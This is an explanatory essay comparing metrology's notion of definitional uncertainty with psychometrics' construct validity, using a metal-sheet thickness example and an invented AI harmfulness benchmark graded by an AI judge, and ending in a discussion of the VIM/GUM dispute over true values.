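# Definitional uncertainty and construct validity: two accounts of what can be wrong with a measurement, and how they apply to AI evaluation scores

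## What are metrologists and psychometricians each trying to establish?

Metrologists, who study physical measurement, try to establish the value of a quantity, such as the temperature of a room, and how uncertain that value is. Psychometricians, who study psychological testing, try to establish what one may conclude from a test score about the person who took the test. Companies and institutes that evaluate AI systems now publish scores for properties such as harmfulness and capability, and both fields have terms for what can be wrong with such scores.

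Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to open a locked car without the key. The chatbot explains in general terms how to do it with a wedge and a long rod, and recommends a locksmith. Two graders use the same rubric (the written grading criteria) to score the answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (detailed help with wrongdoing). One gives it a 2 and the other gives it a 4.

One grader may have skipped half the answer by mistake. Or the rubric may not specify whom to imagine asking the question, so a careful grader who pictures a stranded owner gives a 2, and an equally careful grader who pictures a thief gives a 4. The scale may also not measure harm. If the ratings mostly follow how detailed an answer is, and detail has little to do with whether anyone's car is stolen, the graders could agree perfectly without measuring harm. More than one of these explanations can be true.

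Metrology and psychometrics both have a theory of error, though the two fields have had very little to do with each other. Metrologists would call the problem with the open rubric definitional uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty in a result that comes from the limited detail in the definition of what one is measuring. The scale that misses harm has a problem of what psychometricians call construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the attribute the test's makers intended.

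### Two separate histories

Physicists had laws and units to build on. James Clerk Maxwell, in his 1873 treatise on electricity and magnetism, held that a measurement consists of a unit and the number of times that unit goes into the quantity. He wanted a small set of base units, with physical laws supplying all the others. Density is mass divided by volume, for instance, so units for mass and length also give a unit for density. *Stevens’ forgotten crossroads* (McGrane, 2015) traces how successive versions of this scheme led to the first International System of Units (SI) in 1960.

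All of this took time, and temperature was particularly difficult. Thermometer fluids expand at different rates as they warm, and the ratio between those rates changes with temperature, so two thermometers with different fluids can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagree in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Ernst Mach concluded in 1896 that no fact settles which fluid expands more evenly until somebody chooses a standard. In 1920 Norman Campbell, a physicist whose theory of measurement became very influential, still called the Celsius scale arbitrary because its equal steps were not based on any law of temperature. Thermodynamics provides a firmer basis because it implies an absolute zero, which is where the Kelvin scale starts.

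Mental testing grew out of examinations. In a foreword to *Measurement Across the Sciences* by Mari, Wilson and Maul (2023), Robert Mislevy, a specialist in educational measurement, notes that imperial China selected civil servants by examination and that medieval universities examined their students. Those scores had authority because of the institutions that issued them, whereas physical measurement had by 1900 earned its authority through theory, instruments and results that fitted together.

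Some psychologists tried to build on the physicists' model. In 1860, Gustav Fechner proposed measuring the intensity of a sensation by counting just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a sound or a light that a person can detect. He assumed that each one adds the same amount of sensation. In 1932, the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to examine such claims. Campbell, who was a member, was not persuaded. He argued that sensations can't be combined the way rods can be laid end to end to make a longer rod, and that psychologists had not found regularities universal enough to count as laws. They had shown that people can put sensations in order, but in his view an order alone did not justify sums and ratios.

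Stanley Smith Stevens, a Harvard psychologist whose loudness scale was among the committee's subjects, responded in 1946 by defining measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". He drew on operationalism, the physicist Percy Bridgman's doctrine that a concept means no more than the operations used to apply it. Stevens's teacher Edwin Boring had taken a similar view in 1923, four years before Bridgman set out the doctrine, when he equated intelligence with whatever intelligence tests test. An operational definition like Boring's makes almost anything measurable, but Maul, Torres Irribarra and Wilson (2016) point out in *On the philosophical foundations of psychological measurement* that if the outcome of a procedure is the measurement by definition, there is nothing for it to be wrong about. Most later theorists rejected the strict doctrine for such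 reasons, and Stevens himself probably never held it in that form.

McGrane attributes much of the split to Stevens's 1946 definition of measurement. He argues that psychologists who followed it lost sight of what metrologists were doing and went on to produce tens of thousands of "measures", whereas the SI has fewer than a hundred. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* likewise treats the redefinition as the point of separation. But McGrane also concedes that the definition entrenched a divergence it had not created. The dates support him, since Campbell's complaint about missing laws appeared in the committee's final report of 1940, six years before Stevens's definition. The missing laws and units look like the deeper cause of the split, and Stevens made it respectable to carry on without them.

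There may be good reasons why the laws were never found. Maul and colleagues note that attributes such as college readiness or socio-economic status depend on a particular society at a particular time, so we should not expect them to have invariant relations as mass and volume do. They also report, from their own experience and not from a survey, that most people who work in educational and psychological testing do not know the metrology literature. As evidence, they cite the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, who reviewed the standard handbook *Educational Measurement* and found no discussion in it of what the word "measurement" might mean.

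### A thermometer and a reading test

Temperature and reading comprehension are both running examples in Mari and colleagues, and they serve well for the basic terms.

An instrument turns a property we can't read directly into something we can. In an alcohol thermometer, a warmer bulb produces a taller column. In a reading test, a student's ability shows up as a pattern of right and wrong answers to questions about a passage. A set of test questions, ranging from easy to hard, works roughly like a set of crude thermometers, each with its own threshold temperature, below which the alcohol stays put and above which it jumps to a fixed mark. One such thermometer can only sort objects into those hotter or colder than its threshold. Ten of them, with thresholds at 5, 10, 15 degrees and so on, can place an object between two neighbouring thresholds.

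The analogy fails in two ways. First, readers sometimes miss easy questions and guess hard ones correctly, so psychometricians usually model the probability of a right answer as rising gradually with ability, instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Second, the crude thermometers' thresholds are set using an existing temperature scale, while a test's makers have only the questions and answers and must construct a scale from them. One common solution is to test a large sample of, say, ten-year-olds and set their average at 500 and their standard deviation at 100. A score of 600 then means one standard deviation above the average ten-year-old. This gives the scale a unit of sorts, but one based on the spread of scores in a population rather than on a scientific law.

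The measurand is the quantity that a measurer intends to measure. This definition comes from the third edition of metrology's official vocabulary, the *International vocabulary of metrology*, or VIM3 (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012). An earlier edition defined the measurand as the quantity "subject to measurement", and VIM3 added the measurer's intention. The paper *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* concludes that, in practice, an analyst must think clearly about what to measure and state it at the start.

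The change matters because the property one intends to measure and the property that acts on the instrument can differ. The example in JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand* is a steel rod. The measurand is its length at 20 °C, but the rod is in a room at 23 °C and has expanded a little. The length at 20 °C is the intended property, and the length at 23 °C is the effective property. The difference can be corrected using physics. In a reading test with a passage about cricket, the intended property is reading comprehension, but some mixture of comprehension and knowledge of cricket acts on the test, and no formula can remove the effect of knowing cricket. Noise in the examination room is a simpler problem. Metrologists would call it an influence property, something other than the measurand that affects the instrument's output.

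The true value is the value the measurand actually has, and nobody can observe it directly. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.16 measurement error* defines error as the measured value minus a reference value. When a technician dips a thermometer in melting ice, the reference value is 0 °C, so the technician can compute the error. For an unfamiliar liquid, the reference value is the liquid's true temperature, so the error exists but remains unknown. Error in this sense doesn't imply a mistake, since even a careful measurer with a good instrument has some.

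Error has a systematic part and a random part. If a room is at exactly 20 °C and a thermometer reads 21.1, 20.9 and 21.0, the steady excess of one degree is systematic error, or bias, and the scatter of a tenth of a degree around 21 is random error. Averaging more readings reduces the effect of the scatter but not the bias. Iowa State University's *types of measurement error* (2015) notes that a pattern in the errors does not show without a reference for comparison, so detecting bias takes some knowledge of the true value.

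Psychometricians rarely have anything like melting ice, and their central statistic reflects this. Reliability is the consistency of scores across repetitions, raters or equivalent forms of a test. The classical theory, which goes back to Charles Spearman and others around 1900, splits each observed score into two parts:

observed score = true score + error

If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. If the observed variance is 100, of which 20 is error, reliability is 0.8. A person's "true score" is the average they would get over endless repetitions of the same test, which may not match how well they read. A student who loses five points to the cricket passage every time has a true score that is five points too low, just as the thermometer always reads one degree too high. Because these errors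 are constant, they don't make the measurements less consistent.

A construct is the attribute, such as reading comprehension, that a test's makers want it to measure. It plays much the same role in psychometrics as the measurand does in metrology.

### From an AI system's answers to a percentage

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks and a procedure for scoring an AI system's responses. When each question has one right answer, as in much of mathematics, a program can compare the system's answers with a key. Harmfulness can't be scored with a key, so the evaluator writes a rubric. People can apply it, but they are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an AI judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output. The judge receives the prompt, the answer and the rubric, and returns a rating.

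An invented benchmark has 200 prompts and uses the five-point rubric from the locked-car case. The system under test answers each prompt once. The judge gives 120 answers a 1, 30 a 2, 20 a 3, 18 a 4 and 12 a 5. The evaluator has decided to count anything rated 4 or higher as harmful, so 30 of the 200 answers count as harmful and the published score is 15%.

Averaging the ratings instead gives 1.86, but an average assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Ratings of this kind establish little more than an order, and Campbell would have refused to call them measurements. Metrologists today are less strict. The draft fourth edition of their vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), on which voting closed on 14 July 2026, still counts ordered properties as measurable even where differences between their values have no meaning. It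 also adds a chapter on properties without any order, which would suit the sorting of answers into fraud, weapons and self-harm. Metrologists have also begun to take an interest in AI. A JCGM working group held a workshop on it in November 2025, and according to the minutes in JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), one of the main lessons was that the metrology and AI communities need a shared terminology.

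Here the instrument is the prompts, rubric, judge and cut-off together. The intended property is the harmfulness of the system's answers. The effective property is whatever in those answers affects the judge's rating, which might include their length or tone. Random error arises because most systems answer the same prompt somewhat differently each time, and a judge may not rate the same answer consistently. A judge that is consistently harsher than the rubric warrants would add systematic error.

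Evaluators sometimes publish an error bar with the percentage. If we treat the 200 prompts as a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of the 15% is the square root of 0.15 × 0.85 / 200, or about 2.5 percentage points. This covers random variation in the prompts and answers, but not the choice of cut-off. An evaluator who had counted every answer rated 3 or higher would have published 25% from the same ratings, about four standard errors higher.

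## What is definitional uncertainty, and why can better instruments not remove it?

Moving the cut-off changed the invented benchmark's score from 15% to 25% because nobody had specified how harmful an answer must be to count as harmful. A more consistent judge would not have settled where the cut-off should be. Metrologists have the same problem with much simpler quantities, such as the thickness of a metal sheet, and they treat the missing detail as a separate source of uncertainty.

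JCGM's VIM3 defines definitional uncertainty as the component of measurement uncertainty "resulting from the finite amount of detail in the definition ...". Measurement uncertainty is the dispersion of the values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand. The notes to the entry add that definitional uncertainty is the smallest uncertainty anyone can achieve in practice for a given measurand, and that any change in the descriptive detail leads to a different definitional uncertainty. They also give an older name for the concept, "intrinsic uncertainty".

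The older name comes from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), metrology's standard manual on uncertainty (JCGM, 2008). According to the GUM, one can specify a measurand only by describing it, and a complete description would take an infinite amount of information. Whatever the description leaves open adds some uncertainty to the result, although often too little to matter. Even careful descriptions leave something open. One of the GUM's examples is the speed of sound in dry air at 273.15 K and 101,325 pascals, with the proportions of nitrogen, oxygen, argon and carbon dioxide all stated. That description still assumes infinite plane waves of vanishingly small amplitude, which no laboratory can produce.

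The GUM's main example is the thickness of a sheet of material at a specified temperature. A technician measures the sheet at one place with a micrometer, a precise screw gauge, and corrects the reading for the micrometer's calibration, for the difference between the actual and specified temperatures, and for the slight squeeze the micrometer gives the sheet. The corrected value fully satisfies the definition of the measurand. But the technician would have obtained a different value at another place on the sheet, and that value would have satisfied the definition just as well, because the definition does not specify a place. According to JCGM, the only way to reduce this uncertainty is to define the measurand more completely.

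In the workshop slides *Definitional Uncertainty*, Mari (2016) adds a supplier and a customer to the example. The supplier measures the sheet before shipping it, and the customer gets a different number on arrival, even though both use ideal, error-free micrometers. The sheet may have changed in transit, or they may have measured it at different points on the sheet, in which case neither made an error.

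### Why a better micrometer barely helps

Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Suppose the thickness of the sheet rises steadily from 1.00 mm at one edge to 1.06 mm at the other, and the micrometer has a standard uncertainty (an uncertainty stated as a standard deviation) of 0.002 mm. Since the definition names no place, we treat every point on the sheet as equally admissible. Every thickness in the range is then equally likely, and the standard deviation of a flat distribution like this is half its width divided by the square root of 3:

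0.03 / √3 = 0.0173 mm

To combine independent uncertainties, metrologists add their squares and take the square root of the sum:

√(0.0173² + 0.002²) = 0.0174 mm

If the customer buys a micrometer ten times better, with a standard uncertainty of 0.0002 mm, the combined uncertainty falls by less than one per cent, to 0.0173 mm.

Leaving out definitional uncertainty can also lead people to look for faults that aren't there. Suppose the supplier reports 1.01 mm and the customer 1.05 mm, a gap of 0.04 mm. Based on the first micrometer's uncertainty alone, the difference between two readings has a standard uncertainty of 0.0028 mm. The gap is 14 times that, which would suggest that somebody had made a mistake or damaged the sheet. With definitional uncertainty included, the standard uncertainty of the difference is about 0.025 mm, and a gap 1.6 times as large is not unusual.

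A micrometer measures the effective property, which is the thickness between its jaws. A better micrometer measures that thickness more exactly but doesn't bring it closer to the intended property. The technician could use physics to correct the steel rod's measurement from 23 °C to 20 °C because the definition specified 20 °C, but the definition "the thickness of the sheet" doesn't specify anything to correct towards.

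So a gap between the two properties can arise in two ways. The definition may be clear but the object in the wrong state, as with the warm rod, or the definition may be loose enough that several effective properties satisfy it. Mari, Wilson and Maul (2023) connect the whole gap with definitional uncertainty, but the term seems to fit only the case of a loose definition. If the room temperature were measured inaccurately, the rod's corrected length would be uncertain too, but a better thermometer would reduce that uncertainty.

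Uncertainty can enter a measurement at different points. When someone measures a body's temperature, the thermometer's calibration may have drifted, the warmth of the room may affect the reading, and contact with the thermometer may warm or cool a small body. Better equipment and technique reduce all of these effects. The unit need not add any uncertainty, because the SI has been defined since 2019 by seven constants with exact numerical values. But the phrase "the temperature of the body" assumes that the body has the same temperature throughout. If one end is warmer than the other, no thermometer can determine which temperature the phrase refers to.

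Better instruments even make the problem easier to see. A ruler marked in millimetres would give 1 mm everywhere on the sheet, so nobody would suspect that the sheet's thickness varied. *On the Measurand Definition* (Mari, 2006) gives a similar example, the diameter of a bore drilled in a workpiece. For rough work, "the diameter" is a good enough definition. At higher accuracy, the bore is not a perfect circle, and its diameter depends on where it is measured. Better machining would reduce these differences, but at some level of accuracy the discrete structure of matter prevents the bore from having a single diameter.

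### Four ways to define one thickness

The remedy has to come from a better definition. In *Fundamental Concepts in Measurement*, a chapter of their book, Mari, Wilson and Maul develop the GUM's example by defining the sheet's thickness in four ways, which they call daily-life, operational, statistical and analytical.

| Strategy | Measurand | Effective property | Definitional uncertainty | How far the result transfers |
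|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-life | The thickness of the sheet | The thickness at the place, and in the conditions, of a single reading | Comes from differences between places and from unstated conditions | Somewhat, if a fairly large uncertainty is acceptable |
| Operational | Whatever thickness acts on the instrument, in whatever conditions | The same as the measurand | Zero | Not at all |
| Statistical | The average thickness over the whole sheet, in specified conditions | The thicknesses at all the sampled places | Comes from places that the sampling misses and from gaps in the stated conditions | To anyone who meets the conditions or can correct for them |
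| Analytical | The thickness at a specified point, in specified conditions | The thickness at the place, and in the conditions, of the reading | Comes from vagueness about the point and from gaps in the stated conditions | To anyone who meets the conditions or can correct for them |

With the invented numbers and the original micrometer, the daily-life definition gives the uncertainty of 0.0174 mm calculated earlier. That may be adequate. Someone who only wants to know whether the sheet is closer to 1 mm or 2 mm thick doesn't need a more detailed definition.

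The operational definition reduces the total to 0.002 mm without any extra work. Its definitional uncertainty is zero because the measurand is, by definition, whatever thickness the micrometer happens to meet, so the intended and effective properties cannot differ. The remaining 0.002 mm is the micrometer's own. The definition refers to the thickness between the jaws and not to the number on the display, so the micrometer can still be wrong. (Boring's definition of intelligence as whatever intelligence tests test left no such room.)

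But the result is useless to the customer, because it holds for one spot at one moment, and nobody recorded which spot or what the conditions were. Strictly speaking, the supplier cannot even repeat the measurement, since closing the micrometer a second time would create a new measurand. The operational definition has about a ninth of the uncertainty of the daily-life definition, but the customer learns less about the sheet from it. A small stated uncertainty therefore doesn't prove that a measurement is good. Mari, Wilson and Maul quote the metrologist Ignazio Lira, who similarly says that we cannot tell from the uncertainty alone how carefully somebody modelled the measurand.

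Mari points out that, on a strictly operational view, a bore that gives different readings at different positions has several diameters, and no definition is incomplete. He thinks people seldom accept this because they want a property to have a stable meaning that carries over from one situation to another. A definition can be incomplete only relative to such a meaning, which in this case is the geometrical idea of a diameter.

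The statistical definition does what the better micrometer could not. Suppose the supplier measures at 100 randomly chosen places and averages the readings. The variation between places now contributes 0.0173 / √100, or 0.0017 mm. If we assume that the micrometer's 0.002 mm is a calibration error common to all the readings, so that averaging does not reduce it, the total is

√(0.0017² + 0.002²) = 0.0026 mm

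That is less than a sixth of the daily-life figure, with the same micrometer.

Mari, Wilson and Maul count the unsampled places as a source of definitional uncertainty in this case, which seems doubtful. The average over the whole sheet is a definite quantity however few places the supplier samples, and the GUM lists an incomplete definition and an unrepresentative sample as separate possible sources of uncertainty.

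Under the analytical definition, the supplier marks a point on the sheet and states a temperature. If the sheet is 300 mm wide, its thickness changes by 0.0002 mm for every millimetre across, so a mark that fixes the position to within a millimetre leaves a definitional uncertainty of about 0.0001 mm. The total uncertainty is 0.002 mm, the same as under the operational definition, but now the customer can find the mark, bring the sheet to the stated temperature and check the supplier's figure.

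Still, the analytical definition is not always the best one, because the thickness at a marked point may not interest anybody. A customer who has to slide the sheet into a slot needs its greatest thickness, and one who wants to calculate its weight needs the average. Mari gives the example of a piston and a cylinder, neither of which is perfectly round. An engineer could define the piston's diameter as the greatest distance across it and the cylinder's as the smallest. If the cylinder's diameter is larger than the piston's, the piston will pass through. The engineer could define the diameters in many other ways, but these definitions support a prediction that somebody wants to make and can test.

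A more detailed definition also requires more measurement. A one-metre steel rod grows by roughly 0.012 mm for each degree of warming, so if the room may be anywhere between 15 and 25 °C, "the length of the rod" covers a range of about 0.12 mm. An engineer can leave temperature out of the definition and accept that range, or can remove it by defining the measurand as the length at 20 °C. But then someone must measure the temperature and either control it or correct for it. Temperature becomes a measurand too, with its own influence properties, and the engineer faces the same choice about each of them. One can also widen the definition to make an influence property part of the measurand, as when a test's makers decide that reading comprehension includes knowing the topic of a passage.

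### A component of the total, or a floor under it?

Metrologists have not resolved an ambiguity in the VIM entry. The definition describes definitional uncertainty as one component of the total uncertainty, to be combined with the others, but the first note describes it as the minimum for the total. Mari, Wilson and Maul point this out in a footnote and add that the GUM clearly treats it as a minimum.

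The GUM seems less clear. Its passage on the sheet calls intrinsic uncertainty the minimum uncertainty with which one can determine a measurand. But the same annex opens by describing incomplete definition as the source of "a component of uncertainty", and it ends with a diagram that adds the variance from incomplete definition to the others. A note to JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.26 measurement uncertainty* likewise lists definitional uncertainty among the things that measurement uncertainty includes.

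With a good micrometer, it makes no practical difference whether definitional uncertainty is treated as a component of the total or as a floor under it. In the example, the micrometer's standard uncertainty is 0.002 mm and the definitional uncertainty is 0.0173 mm. Combining them as components gives a total of 0.0174 mm, and using the definitional uncertainty as a floor gives 0.0173 mm. The difference would be larger with a cheap micrometer whose standard uncertainty is 0.02 mm. Combining the components would give 0.0265 mm, but the floor would have no effect because 0.02 mm is already above it, and the technician would report 0.02 mm. The two treatments differ most when the two uncertainties are equal, where combining them gives a total 41% larger.

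The component reading suits the sheet better. When we combine uncertainties by adding their squares and taking the root, the result is never smaller than any one of them. A component is therefore also a floor, though a floor need not be a component, and both the definition and its first note are true. The floor reading also leaves out how the two sources of uncertainty combine in the cheap micrometer's measurement of 1.03 mm, which is uncertain both because the micrometer is poor and because nobody said where to measure.

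Treating definitional uncertainty as a component can lead to double counting. The GUM's method for estimating it is to measure at different places with the same method and instruments, and the scatter of those readings already includes the micrometer's random error. A technician who then adds the micrometer's full uncertainty will count that random error twice. Treating definitional uncertainty as a floor is also useful, mainly when nobody can express the vagueness of a definition as a standard deviation. Even then, one can sometimes give an approximate lower limit for the uncertainty of any result.

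### Which quantity, and what value

Mari offers a way to see why the two readings compete. A measurement result has the form of an equation, with a quantity on the left and a value on the right. We identify the quantity by what he calls its address, a description that picks it out before any instrument is applied, and the measurement then supplies the value. Either side can be uncertain. He illustrates this with the height of someone called Eran:

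| Statement | Uncertainty of address | Uncertainty of value |
|---|---|---|
| Eran is 1.80 m tall | Small | Small |
| Someone in this room is 1.80 m tall | Large | Small |
| Eran is 1.75 to 1.85 m tall | Small | Large |
| Someone in this room is 1.75 to 1.85 m tall | Large | Large |

Definitional uncertainty is uncertainty about which quantity a value describes. A better tape measure narrows the range in the third statement but doesn't help identify the person in the second. "The thickness of the sheet is 1.030 mm" resembles the second statement because it gives a precise value for a loosely identified quantity.

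Mari leaves open whether uncertainty of address belongs in the uncertainty budget, the list of components that go into the total, or only sets a limit to it. To include it in the budget, we have to convert it into an uncertainty of value, which requires knowing how the value varies across the possible addresses and how much weight each address deserves. For the sheet, we knew that the thickness varied from 1.00 to 1.06 mm, and we gave every point the same weight.

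The 0.0173 mm figure, however, depends on the assumption of equal weights. If people in the trade always measure near the middle of a sheet, the points near the edges deserve less weight and the figure should be smaller. A supplier who has no basis for choosing weights can report that the thickness lies between 1.00 and 1.06 mm, depending on where it is measured. Metrology allows a result to be an interval or a whole distribution instead of a single value with a standard deviation.

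### Putting a number on missing detail

The conversion is harder for most measurands than it was for the sheet. Mari, Wilson and Maul write that quantifying definitional uncertainty depends on the context and that they know of no generally applicable technique. Metrologists evaluate an uncertainty either from the statistics of repeated readings (Type A) or from other information, such as a calibration certificate or experience (Type B). In his slides, Mari expects definitional uncertainty to require mostly Type B methods. But he also asks whether anyone can reliably quantify it, since it is missing information, or whether the result is an "uncertain uncertainty".

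Measuring the sheet at many places shows how much uncertainty comes from the definition not specifying a place. But the GUM also lists the humidity, the air pressure, the way the sheet is supported and its orientation to gravity, none of which the definition mentions and any of which might conceivably affect the thickness. A technician could vary each of these, but not a condition that nobody has thought of, and the GUM warns that a definition may omit something because its author wrongly assumed that it had no effect. An estimate of definitional uncertainty built up this way covers only the omissions that someone has noticed, so it will tend to be too low.

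In practice, metrologists usually choose a target uncertainty, the largest they can tolerate for their purpose, and define the measurand in enough detail that the definitional uncertainty is negligible by comparison. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) asked for this wording in its comments on a draft of the vocabulary's fourth edition, and the convener accepted it (JCGM, 2023). The draft that ISO/IEC put to the vote in 2026 keeps the entry under a longer name, "definitional measurement uncertainty". If the customer's target is 0.1 mm, the sheet's definitional uncertainty of 0.0173 mm matters little, but a target of 0.005 mm requires a more detailed definition than "the thickness".

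Redefining a measurand to remove its definitional uncertainty works well in a laboratory that is free to choose what it measures. In *What is measurement uncertainty?*, Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) observe that most everyday measurands have some definitional uncertainty, and that redefining them to remove it is not usually appropriate. They would rather metrologists developed mathematical tools for such cases, which also puts them on one side of a dispute about whether a measurand must have a single true value.

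Metrologists sometimes disagree about which cases count as definitional uncertainty. The first committee draft of the fourth edition used the example of glucose in blood plasma, whose level depends on where in the circulation the sample is taken. A comment submitted through ISO objected that this had nothing to do with definitional uncertainty, since the laboratory measures the glucose with the same uncertainty wherever the sample was taken. IUPAC thought the example could be taken for a sampling problem. The convener deleted it but kept another that had drawn the same objections, reasoning that its incomplete definition could matter where high accuracy is required.

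The ISO objection holds only if the measurand is the glucose in the tube. That is close to an operational definition and has the usual drawback of describing the sample, when a doctor wants to know about the patient. If the measurand is "the patient's blood glucose", its value depends on the part of the circulation, which the phrase does not specify.

IUPAC's objection is more serious, because limited sampling and an incomplete definition can produce the same scatter in the readings. One way to tell them apart is to ask what more sampling would achieve. If the measurand is the average thickness of the sheet, readings at more places bring the result closer to a single value. If it is defined only as "the thickness", more readings show the range from 1.00 to 1.06 mm in finer detail, but someone still has to specify which thickness they want.

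## Must what is measured have a single true value?

An uneven metal sheet has many thicknesses, and they all fit the definition "the thickness of the sheet" equally well unless someone specifies which one they want. Metrologists used to assume that a measurand had one true value and that measuring meant getting as close to it as possible. JCGM's VIM3 calls this the Error Approach. Under the newer Uncertainty Approach, a measurer reports a set of values that are reasonable for the measurand given the available information. According to the VIM3, even the most refined measurement cannot narrow this set to a single value, because no definition is complete.

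### From error to uncertainty

The requirements for the GOES-R weather satellites follow the Error Approach. As *Translating Radiometric Requirements for Satellite Sensors to Match International Standards* explains, they define the accuracy of a satellite product as its systematic difference from "ground truth". But nobody has access to the ground truth, only to readings from other instruments, which also have errors.

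*French on London and Bauer, and QBism* (2025), a paper on the philosophy of quantum physics, gives two reasons metrologists turned against the idea of a true value. First, we can only compare instrument readings with each other, so a true value seemed unknowable in principle. Second, in many applications, no single value seemed able to serve as the true value.

The Error Approach also had a practical gap. Suppose a thermometer's maker guarantees that it is never off by more than 0.5 °C, and its readings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. The guarantee limits the systematic error, the scatter describes the random error, and metrologists had no agreed rule for combining the two. In 1977, the International Committee for Weights and Measures asked for a recommendation on how to express uncertainty, and the GUM eventually followed in 1993. Its solution is to describe the unknown bias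 with a probability distribution as well. If every bias between −0.5 and +0.5 °C is equally likely, the standard uncertainty from the bias is 0.5/√3, or 0.29 °C, and the uncertainty of one reading is

√(0.29² + 0.2²) = 0.35 °C

Calculating this does not require knowing the true temperature. The GUM calls the true value and the error unknowable, and its definition of uncertainty mentions neither.

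The GUM still works with a single value. Its methods usually calculate the measurand from other quantities, as when a chemist calculates density from mass and volume, and one mass and one volume give only one density. The VIM3's notes explain that the GUM treats definitional uncertainty as negligible compared with the other components of uncertainty, so that the measurand has an "essentially unique" true value. Neglecting it often makes little difference. If the definitional uncertainty is a fifth of all the other uncertainty combined, including it raises the total by only 2%. But for the metal sheet, it was almost nine times the micrometer's own uncertainty.

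### Should uncertainty mean doubt about the true value?

In 2023, JCGM published a new introduction to the GUM that again refers to a true value. The edition issued by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), defines measurement uncertainty as the doubt that remains about "the true value of the measurand" after a measurement. The VIM3 instead defines it as a parameter, such as a standard deviation, that describes the dispersion of values.

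The new wording came from Antonio Possolo, a statistician at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had already adopted it. His *Measurement uncertainty redefined* (2025) traces it to a beginner's guide that Stephanie Bell wrote for Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1999. The JCGM working group responsible for the GUM wanted the same change in the VIM's fourth edition. JCGM's proposed version for the VIM omits "true" as redundant but still refers to "the value", in the singular.

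Walter Bich, who convenes the GUM group, argued for the change at a public webinar in July 2025. According to Bich's slides, *Measurement uncertainty* (2025), the old definition is too close to that of standard uncertainty, which is only one way of expressing uncertainty. It also fits poorly when a measurement has several outputs or when the result is a category, as in AI classification. "Doubt" covers all these cases, and the GUM says that "uncertainty" means doubt. Bich expects no effect on laboratories' practice, because they would go on reporting the same standard deviations, intervals and distributions.

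In *What is measurement uncertainty?*, published that December, Mari and five co-authors agree that "parameter" is too narrow, but would replace it with "mathematical entity". They object that a doubt is a psychological entity, and ask whether metrologists should write uncertainty budgets as lists of doubts for a psychologist to analyse. They accept that degrees of belief play a part in evaluating uncertainty, but think the new definition confuses how people evaluate uncertainty with what it is.

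The disagreement seems to have little practical effect. Both sides would report the same numbers, and according to a note to the proposed definition, a probability distribution can describe the doubt fully. If the change makes no difference in the laboratory, the case for it rests on clarity, and thirty years of familiarity with the current wording is some reason to keep it.

Mari and colleagues also object to tying uncertainty to a value that nobody generally knows. They grant that the parameters of a statistical model have true values, but point out that a metrologist measures a property of an object, not a parameter of a model. They like the GUM's older definition partly because people who believe in true values and people who don't can both accept it. Bich regards the true value as a key element of estimation theory, the statistical basis of data analysis, and adds that in several cases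 we know it exactly. (The speed of light in a vacuum, which the SI fixes by definition, would be one.)

Possolo (2015) argues in *Simple Guide for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results* that uncertainty concerns the measurand's true value, not the number somebody obtained, which may be the best point on this side. A technician who reads 1.030 mm on a display doesn't doubt that it shows 1.030. Mari and colleagues prefer to speak of doubt about the "validity" of the measured value. They allow that a valid value could be one that is close to a true value, or one that properly conveys the information gained from the measurement. The two approaches may be less opposed than the VIM3 suggests. In a referee report, Possolo (2021) called error and uncertainty complementary interpretations of the same doubt.

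The disagreement over whether the value is unique is more substantive. "The true value" implies that there is exactly one, and Mari and colleagues conclude that the new definition applies only to measurands with no definitional uncertainty, which would exclude most everyday measurands.

Bich acknowledges that uniqueness is controversial. In his slides, he cites a clause in the GUM about phenomena that only a distribution of values can represent, or that depend on something such as time. In those cases, the measurands are the quantities that describe the distribution or the dependence. Blood pressure, for instance, changes all day. A doctor following this clause could measure its average and standard deviation over 24 hours, each of which has a single value.

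But suppose that a patient's systolic pressure varies between 110 and 150 mmHg over the day, and a perfect monitor records every heartbeat. The doctor has no doubt about any reading, but still can't give one number for "the patient's blood pressure". Under the VIM3's definition, the values one could reasonably attribute to this measurand span a range of 40 mmHg. The proposed definition gives no clear answer, since the doctor has nothing left to find out and there is no single value to be in doubt about.

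The clause that Bich cites avoids the problem by replacing one loosely defined measurand with two definite ones. That is often the best thing to do, but somebody has to choose the 24-hour average over, say, the average while the patient is awake. Until they do, the answer to "what is the patient's blood pressure?" has an uncertainty that more readings cannot reduce, and a general definition of measurement uncertainty ought to cover it. Mari and colleagues seem to be right on this point. When definitional uncertainty is negligible, it is reasonable, and sufficient, to assume a single true value.

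The dispute delayed the vocabulary. JCGM's *27th Meeting* (2025) records a worry that the dispute could undermine years of work on the fourth edition. BIPM's *Webinar explores future definition of ‘measurement uncertainty’* (2025) reports that more than 2,000 people took part and about 450 answered a poll. Two thirds of respondents favoured the new definition, but half wanted more justification for it, including some who favoured it.

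JCGM's background note for the webinar said that its two working groups agreed on the new definition. According to the minutes JCGM published in 2026, the groups had failed to agree, so the group responsible for the VIM had kept the VIM3 definition in its draft. JCGM sent that draft to its member organisations for a vote and deferred substantive technical comments to a later edition. If the members accept it, the VIM and the introduction to the GUM will define measurement uncertainty differently. The ISO/IEC draft also allows both views of the true value. It defines terms such as error and accuracy relative to a reference value, and counts a true value as one kind of reference value.

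### When laboratories disagree by more than they should

If several laboratories measure something that has a single true value, and each estimates its uncertainty correctly, their results should differ by about as much as those uncertainties predict. They often differ by more. Metrologists call the excess dark uncertainty, a term the chemists Thompson and Ellison used in 2011. In *Titanic overconfidence*, Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026) note that inconsistent results are also a persistent problem with physical constants, material properties and clinical trials.

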